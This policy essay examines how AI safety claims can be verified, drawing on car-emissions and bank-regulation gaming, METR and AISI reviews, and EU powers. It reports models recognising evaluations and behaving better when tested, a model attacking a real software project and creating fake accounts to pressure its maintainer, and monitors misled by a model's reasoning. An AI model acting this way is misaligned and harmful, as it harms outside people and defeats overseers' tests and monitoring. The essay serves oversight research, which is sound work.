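Reynaert and Sallee measured how much fuel cars used on the road with records from a Dutch fuel-card company for 2004 to 2015. Drivers entered their odometer reading each time they bought fuel, so the researchers could divide the litres bought by the distance driven since the last visit. On average, drivers bought about 45 litres after 671 kilometres, or 6.7 litres per 100 kilometres. If such a car's official figure were 5.0, the gap would be 34 percent.

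From 2006 to 2014, official fuel consumption, measured in the laboratory, fell from 6.2 to less than 4 litres per 100 kilometres, but consumption on the road fell much less. The gap between the two was around 12 percent for the oldest cars and almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the improvement in the laboratory figures was false. They used about 24 million of the original 66 million fuel stops, by 266,616 drivers, after removing unreliable records. Many drivers had typed in zeros or random numbers.

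Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could affect the size of the gap, but it would explain the gap's growth only if their habits had changed a lot relative to everyone else's. The growth remained when the researchers controlled for car model, fuel type and month of driving, and it appeared at every major carmaker.

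Carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the test, and no rule expressly stopped them from modifying the cars they submitted. Media and industry accounts describe them removing mirrors and optional equipment, taping over seams in the bodywork and overinflating the tyres. An inspector watching such a test could have confirmed that the laboratory recorded the right number for that car, but would have learned little from it about the cars on sale.

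Customers had little reason to object. In Reynaert and Sallee's model of the market, buyers were about €200 per car better off when carmakers gamed the test, because avoiding an expensive improvement kept prices down. That figure excludes the harm from the extra emissions, which mostly falls on other people. AI users could be in a similar position, since a weaker classifier wrongly blocks fewer of their harmless requests, and the people at risk from a weapon may not be customers.

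### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulation resembles AI safety policy in that large banks can use their own models to estimate the risk that a rule is meant to control. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the international Basel II rules, riskier loans require more capital. A bank with an approved internal model estimates each borrower's probability of default, and a lower estimate generally means that the bank needs less capital.

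*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compares loans German banks made under a new system based on internal models with loans still under the old one. The comparison was possible because the banks moved to internal models in stages. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. If a bank expected 2 percent of its loans to default, an error of one point would mean 50 percent more defaults than expected.

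Loans made under the internal models defaulted more often than the others, although the models rated them as safer for regulatory purposes. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk, but they left it out of the figures they gave their regulator.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, checked such estimates in another way, by comparing the figures that different banks gave for a borrower they had jointly lent to. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, as one would expect if the need to save capital influenced their estimates.

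Researchers could detect these errors because defaults are common enough to count. Nobody can check a developer's estimate that its model has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe this way. Researchers could still compare several organisations' estimates for the same AI model, but those estimates might all share the same mistake.

### When an AI model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, because tests often look artificial. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, its developer can in good faith report a result that is accurate for the test but misleading about ordinary use.

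In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which was which. Given one random test and one random piece of real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for chance.

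A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But when they altered how aware the model was of being tested, it took covert actions more often when it was less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests.

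*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. Later in April 2026, AISI warned that its tests of newer models could not show that those models would never undermine such work. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

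### AISI's July 2026 incident

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

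AISI then investigated how far the behaviour reflected a failure of alignment. Alignment means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. For the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works.

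| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | It suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 153 of 200 runs ended early because the model reached its limit on text |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results |
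| Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it gave up, it was mainly because of practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but were also far more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. The newer models' main stated reason for holding back was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is some evidence of real improvement, but a model that had recognised the test might give the same reason.

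A rule based only on the attack rate would pass both models that scored zero in the table, although each result has a different weakness. Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it recognised the test. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked impractical, so its zero is weak evidence of how it would behave if an attack were easier.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra might have attacked less if it had thought the targets were real. But models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that signs of this appeared in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real.

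The format of a test can also affect its result. AISI replayed the incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued its attack in every run. But when AISI asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A developer that only asked the model questions would have given it a good result.

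### From a clean test to real use

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a test can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share *q* of runs, and misbehaves at a rate *b* in the rest. The test will then show misbehaviour in a share (1 − *q*)*b* of runs. If *q* is 90 percent, a measured rate of 0.3 percent would mean a rate of 3 percent when the model does not suspect a test, which is usually the case in ordinary use.

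A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Zero attacks in 300 independent runs would normally put the 95 percent upper bound on the attack rate at about 1 percent. If the model recognised 270 of those runs as tests, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the upper bound rises to nearly 10 percent. If it recognised all 300, the result gives no upper bound.

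These are worst-case figures, because a model that recognises a test might have behaved just as well if it hadn't. In practice, nobody can measure *q* reliably. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The first figure could be too low because the model may have had suspicions it didn't write down, and the second could be too high because the question itself may have prompted some of the answers.

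An outsider who repeated AISI's test would probably get similar attack rates, but would not learn whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. It would be more useful to vary how easily the model can recognise the same scenario as a test and compare the results, as Schoen and colleagues did with o3.

### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Someone still has to interpret the test results, and that person may work for a company that an unfavorable conclusion would harm. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the pause attached to the higher capability thresholds in Anthropic's old policy could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little public benefit that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track.

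He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, though an outsider has only his word for that.

Pressure matters most when the evidence could support either answer, because a company can then reach the convenient conclusion without misreporting any test results. Karnofsky describes a wide "grey zone" where the evidence is this unclear. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections without being sure that they were needed. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

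Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic consequence. He expects people to find it easier to be honest in a Risk Report that describes the current level of risk than in a document that has to show that the company met a standard. This may well produce better assessments, but a finding of high risk would no longer oblige the company to stop. The alternative is to keep the consequence and have someone outside the company make the judgement.

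### Tests held by outsiders

An outside tester can choose the questions, keep them secret and publish an unfavourable result. This removes many of the developer's opportunities to make choices in its own favour, but only if the tester gets the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI published results for the model the following month. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides each time whether to submit a model, but a law could require submission before release.

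A model can recognise a test even when an independent body runs it, as happened in AISI's own experiments. Independent testers also make mistakes. The July incident happened during AISI's testing, and AISI's decision to allow internet access gave the model a way to reach real people.

### Unannounced tests

The Volkswagen case suggests testing a product in conditions where its maker does not expect a test. For AI, an outsider could use an ordinary customer account and mix test requests with normal work, or a company could add test tasks to its employees' daily use of a model. Neither the developer's safety team nor the model would have an obvious sign of the test.

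This works best for harmless tests. Testing whether a model will attack a stranger's software requires either a real stranger or a convincing imitation, and AISI had difficulty with both. Internet access made the original exercise realistic, but it also let the model act against real people, and AISI no longer allows it by default. The later simulations were safe but easier to recognise. AISI built its replay from records of a real incident, but still had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because the model so often suspected a simulation.

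### Monitoring in use

Monitoring avoids the problem of imitation because it observes the model doing real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed an earlier model for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use. The institute argues that control should rely mainly on gradual release, continuous monitoring and repeated authorisation, and that tests before release are a necessary first step.

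A monitor can miss things too, especially if it relies on the model's own account of its actions. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks on poor grounds, for example by treating ordinary signs that a programmer used AI tools as evidence that the programmer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

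Monitoring also finds a problem only after the model has begun to cause it. That delay may be acceptable if a model misuses an employee's account for an hour, but not if it helps someone make a weapon.

### Incident reports

Requiring companies to report incidents gives outsiders evidence from real use to compare with the developer's test results, though companies can report only the incidents they find. A serious incident soon after a system passes a test would be a strong reason to doubt the test.

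In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missing records in August while preparing transcripts for METR, so the prospect of outside review helped expose the error. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

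A company that searches this thoroughly may report more incidents than a less careful rival whose models behave worse. If a regulator punished companies for reporting more incidents, they would have a reason to search less. A low count is reassuring only if the company also discloses where and how it looked.

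## What reviewers could check at each level of access

Some outside reviewers of AI developers read only what the companies publish. Reviewers from METR have also read confidential risk reports, and between August and October 2026 a METR team worked at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing staff. With more access, reviewers could test claims that the public had to take on trust, but the company still decided what they could see and, to varying degrees, what they could publish.

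### Public documents

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, when it changed the text and how exact the wording is. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 percent.

Such scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. A company with excellent security would score badly if it described that security in one vague sentence, and a company that published detailed rules could score well even if it ignored them. The low median still matters for verification, because if a company has made no commitment, nobody can show that it broke one.

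The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, complained that Anthropic states its ASL-3 measures as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. This is fair to the security standard, which promised protection against "most attackers", but less fair to the list of controls that Anthropic published alongside it. An auditor could test several of those controls, including two-party authorization, but a reader without access to the company couldn't.

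Public documents can also reveal failures, though usually only those that the company has found and chosen to disclose. Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. It also rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons higher than it had before.

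A classifier that isn't running properly should be easy to detect. Depending on the nature of the gap, an auditor might have found it in the first month by comparing request counts. That comparison requires internal records, and METR's published reviews from that period covered other subjects.

Outsiders can get some evidence about outcomes by testing a model once the public can use it, as FAR.AI did with its jailbreak comparison. METR has also tested models this way, but not often. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and the developers took part in 12 of them. The other three concerned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Tests of a released model provide no evidence about how well the developer guards the weights or what its unreleased models can do.

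### A confidential report

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The METR staff worked from a single document, the internal version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. They examined the company's argument about models that might pursue unintended aims while doing important work, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

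A reviewer who can read only the internal report can check whether the evidence it describes supports its conclusions, and whether the public version leaves out anything important. This is useful for an outcome claim such as "the risk is low", because the claim rests on an argument that the reviewer can examine for flaws. It is much less useful for prescribed safeguards. If the internal report stated that two people approve every export of weights, the reviewer would have a more detailed self-attestation than the public had, but would still not have seen the system block an export that lacked those approvals.

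Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes in response to its comments and did not alter their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers may leave out things they expect the company to block. There is no sign that this happened here, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

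### A report and some of the evidence behind it

METR had access to more material in several other reviews. The first, in October 2025, concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the work of the people using them. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, among other material. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, so readers of the public version had some assurance from an organisation that had seen the redacted text.

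An Anthropic speaker says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR could also request information directly from many parts of the company. METR disagreed with some details but accepted that the risk was very low. It assumed the company was cooperating, and acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

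METR was more critical of Anthropic's next major report. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research alone.

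METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. METR agreed with the conclusion because its own later tests had shown that the model could not do the work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

Anthropic would pass an outcome standard that requires the risk to be low, but the original report would fail one that requires the developer to *show* that the risk is low, which is what a regulator reviewing a safety case would normally require. A regulator that didn't specify which it meant could end up in a long dispute with a company whose model was safe but whose evidence was poor.

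Outside review also seems to have improved the documents. METR wrote a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the February report. In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed both the original and a revised draft of a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Public readers could also have criticised the reports, but without seeing the unredacted text.

Even so, METR did not examine everything that Anthropic withheld. The February report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic had explicitly asked for an opinion on its redactions.

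### Inside the company

METR's next assessment of Anthropic was much more intensive. For just over eleven weeks from 12 August 2026, METR had a team at the company equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team wanted to know how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI helping with the research.

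The reviewers also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date a new model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that someone who watches only public launches would miss that date, even though the model may already be helping to build its successor by then. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

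Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and called this estimate substantially uncertain.

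This shows how hard it can be to verify a claim about results, even from inside the company. The reviewers had data, time and helpful staff, but could still only narrow the answer to a wide range. Employees also disagreed with one another. In informal polls, their estimates of the boost to their own work averaged about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence, while one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

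#### The dispute over the early-warning threshold

Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the company's August Risk Report had to address whether its models had reached it. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

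METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

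The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not have learned from it that Anthropic thought the models might be above the threshold. METR could discover this by comparing two versions of one document, without spending eleven weeks in the company's offices.

The case also shows that precise requirements are not always easier to verify. A factor of two is as precise as the three-foot rule for railway vegetation, but nobody can currently measure research acceleration well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. When acceleration is close to two, a developer and a reviewer could each reasonably conclude either that the threshold has been reached or that it hasn't.

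#### What the redactions left to trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's two November reports, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

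Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up AI research is likely to include ideas that rivals could copy. But the public cannot check this reason, and METR recorded it without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

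METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Another team might have looked at the same material and estimated a factor of 1.4. The redactions would matter less if METR had simply counted 400 exports and found two approvals for each, because readers would then only have to trust its honesty and its arithmetic.

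Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI's agents, had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that other scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and decide for themselves what it means. Publishing the evidence would also let companies learn from each other's safety methods and make it easier to tell rigorous evaluators from ones that are too friendly to the companies they evaluate.

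Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right goal yet. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or disprove cleanly, so outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence. She concedes that full transparency isn't achievable. Her own team published its methodology for the OpenAI investigation but not its prompts or code.

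#### Named measures

METR's November reports concerned the speed of research, so they are not evidence that Anthropic's access controls or classifiers work. METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have been closer to an ordinary audit. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The division might have been one of the easier things to verify because a reviewer can count computing power, though some cases would be hard to classify.

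Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested one of OpenAI's safeguards, the system that monitors its internal AI agents, in a three-week exercise inside the company and found vulnerabilities. Someone reading OpenAI's documents could have confirmed that the monitor existed, but not that it had weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production system. METR has not verified the patches, so for now that claim rests on self-attestation.

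METR had also run a pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it, reports that METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities, alignment and control measures. METR wrote a private report on each company and published its first Frontier Risk Report. Working with four developers gives a reviewer a basis for comparison that no amount of access to one company can provide.

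### Two checks in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether the company has followed the policy's procedures. This review is easy to confuse with METR's reviews of Risk Reports, but the policy limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

| | Procedural compliance review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
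| Main question | Did Anthropic carry out the steps it promised? | Does the evidence support Anthropic's conclusions about risk? |
| When the policy requires it | About once a year | Only in narrow circumstances |
| A problem it should find | Anthropic published a Risk Report two months late | The report counts a missing survey answer as a "no" |
| A problem it could miss | The report was punctual but badly argued | Anthropic skipped a step that the report does not mention |
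| Published results | Apparently none | Several, by METR |

The procedural review should be the easier of the two. A reviewer could compare publication dates with deadlines, check that at least 200 employees had access to the full Risk Report, and check that Anthropic had disclosed each redaction. Two competent reviewers should reach nearly the same answers, and Anthropic could publish most of those answers without revealing anything about how it trains models.

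Yet Anthropic does not seem to have published the result of any such third-party review. The four shortfalls it disclosed in 2024 came from its own review of its compliance. METR's reviews don't fill this gap, because METR assessed arguments about risk rather than the simpler question of whether the company had followed each procedure.

A procedural review that found no problems would show little about safety by itself, but it would still be worth publishing. If a company misses its own deadlines or forgets to disclose redactions, outsiders have a reason to be more careful with its other claims. The review would also take little time compared with an eleven-week investigation.

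### How independent the reviewers are

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared this to how regulators sometimes embed supervisors in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered flatly that it is not.

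Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for financial auditors. Gyges's second objection is to METR's size, since it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands of staff and millions of users.

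Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Some of its funding came through a RAND programme backed by Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky used to lead that grant-maker, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. Finally, Gyges objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

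Anthropic published its terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which requires evaluators to be independent. For example, they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with others. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes the company as saying it cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

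These terms are clearly better than those for the review of 20 October, when Anthropic still had a veto. How much better depends on the redaction categories. METR's November reports describe a right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the October list. If future reviews follow the list, readers may see considerably more, but a broad reading of "model architecture" could still allow much of the evidence about algorithmic progress to be redacted.

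METR's conduct counts against the harshest version of Gyges's argument. It published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including that a Risk Report's evidence was inadequate and that the company may have crossed a threshold it publicly denied crossing. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR's work.

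The objections about size and authority are harder to answer. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which is enough to investigate one question in depth but not to audit a company. Six people could do more, but in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says that expertise and repeatable tests are important as well as access. When Anthropic withdrew the check on computing power, METR could report the decision but not reverse it. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

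### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the terms of an auditor's job can matter. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning to check whether the auditors had reported honestly. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

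Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The new system also led the audited plants to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Unlike the old Gujarat auditors, METR takes no fee, but it needs access, and a company that controls access has some of the same influence as one that controls payment. A comparable reform in AI would have a public body choose the evaluator, pay for the work and guarantee access. There are few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would be difficult at first.

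The repeat measurements would work well for prescribed safeguards. A second team could recount the export approvals or resend test messages to a classifier, and a disagreement would show that one team had made a mistake. Many outcome claims can't be checked this way. If two teams estimate research acceleration at 1.4 and 2, nobody knows the true figure, so it is much harder to reward an evaluator for being right.

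### Powers that do not depend on consent

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can review a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so.

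If a developer refuses access for an evaluation that the Commission has a right to carry out, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal. By contrast, METR could only report that Anthropic had dropped a planned check.

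These powers are better suited to testing some outcomes than to checking internal controls. With access to a model, the AI Office could attack its safeguards and see how long they last. It would probably have to rely on documents to find out whether two people approve every export of the weights, because the power to evaluate a model does not clearly extend to watching an engineer try to export them without a second person's approval. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Much of METR's most informative evidence concerned unreleased models, and the exemption could prevent the AI Office from getting similar evidence.

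Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing teams, but it depends on developers' cooperation, so Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without submitting it first. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. The committee can urge ministers to act, but AISI would need legislation to get a legal right of access.

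## Rules that combine required measures with outcome tests

The main argument for a hybrid standard, which requires both a list of safeguards and a test of the result, is that a developer that gets around one will often fail the other. A one-word filter might satisfy a rule that requires "a classifier", but it would fail red-teaming. An excellent classifier that doesn't run on a tenth of the traffic could pass red-teaming on the company's app, but a comparison of request counts would reveal the gap.

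Rule-writers can combine required measures with outcome tests in several ways. They can require a minimum set of specific measures and also test performance. They can state a goal and list measures for reaching it, but accept equivalent ones. They can have each developer write its own plan and then hold the developer to it. Or they can start with broad principles and add specific rules as safety practice matures. Actual rules tend to mix these designs.

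### A floor and a test: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets minimum security measures for models that reach "High" capability, meaning that they could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. It requires multi-factor authentication, access logs, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, all of which an auditor could check. Access to the model itself only "may require additional approvals", so the framework does not require two-party authorization for reading the weights.

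For misuse, the framework pairs examples of safeguards with examples of tests.

| What OpenAI would claim | Example safeguards | Example tests |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get dangerous help | Training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge | Red-teaming that measures success against resources spent, jailbreak bounties, the number of jailbreaks seen in use |
| Monitors stop misuse in time | Models that detect harmful requests, human investigators, bans | Attacks on the monitors, time taken to fix a known jailbreak, testers' success at opening accounts undetected |
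| Only trustworthy people get access | Identity checks, gradual release to wider groups | Gradual release to a wider group, with monitoring for abuse |

An outside reviewer could easily apply some of these tests. For example, the reviewer could calculate the time taken to fix a jailbreak from two dates in the company's records. The test for trustworthy access is much weaker because it is nearly the same as one of the safeguards it is meant to test.

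OpenAI's process also requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. Its examples give no figures, however, and the company warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. The Future of Life Institute made the same point when it compared company policies in 2025. It noted that Google DeepMind also declined to specify its security measures, because it expected them to change substantially, and referred instead to RAND's security levels.

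OpenAI mostly controls the testing too. It will work with third parties to test safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and if good testers are available. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, but it would have to acknowledge this publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

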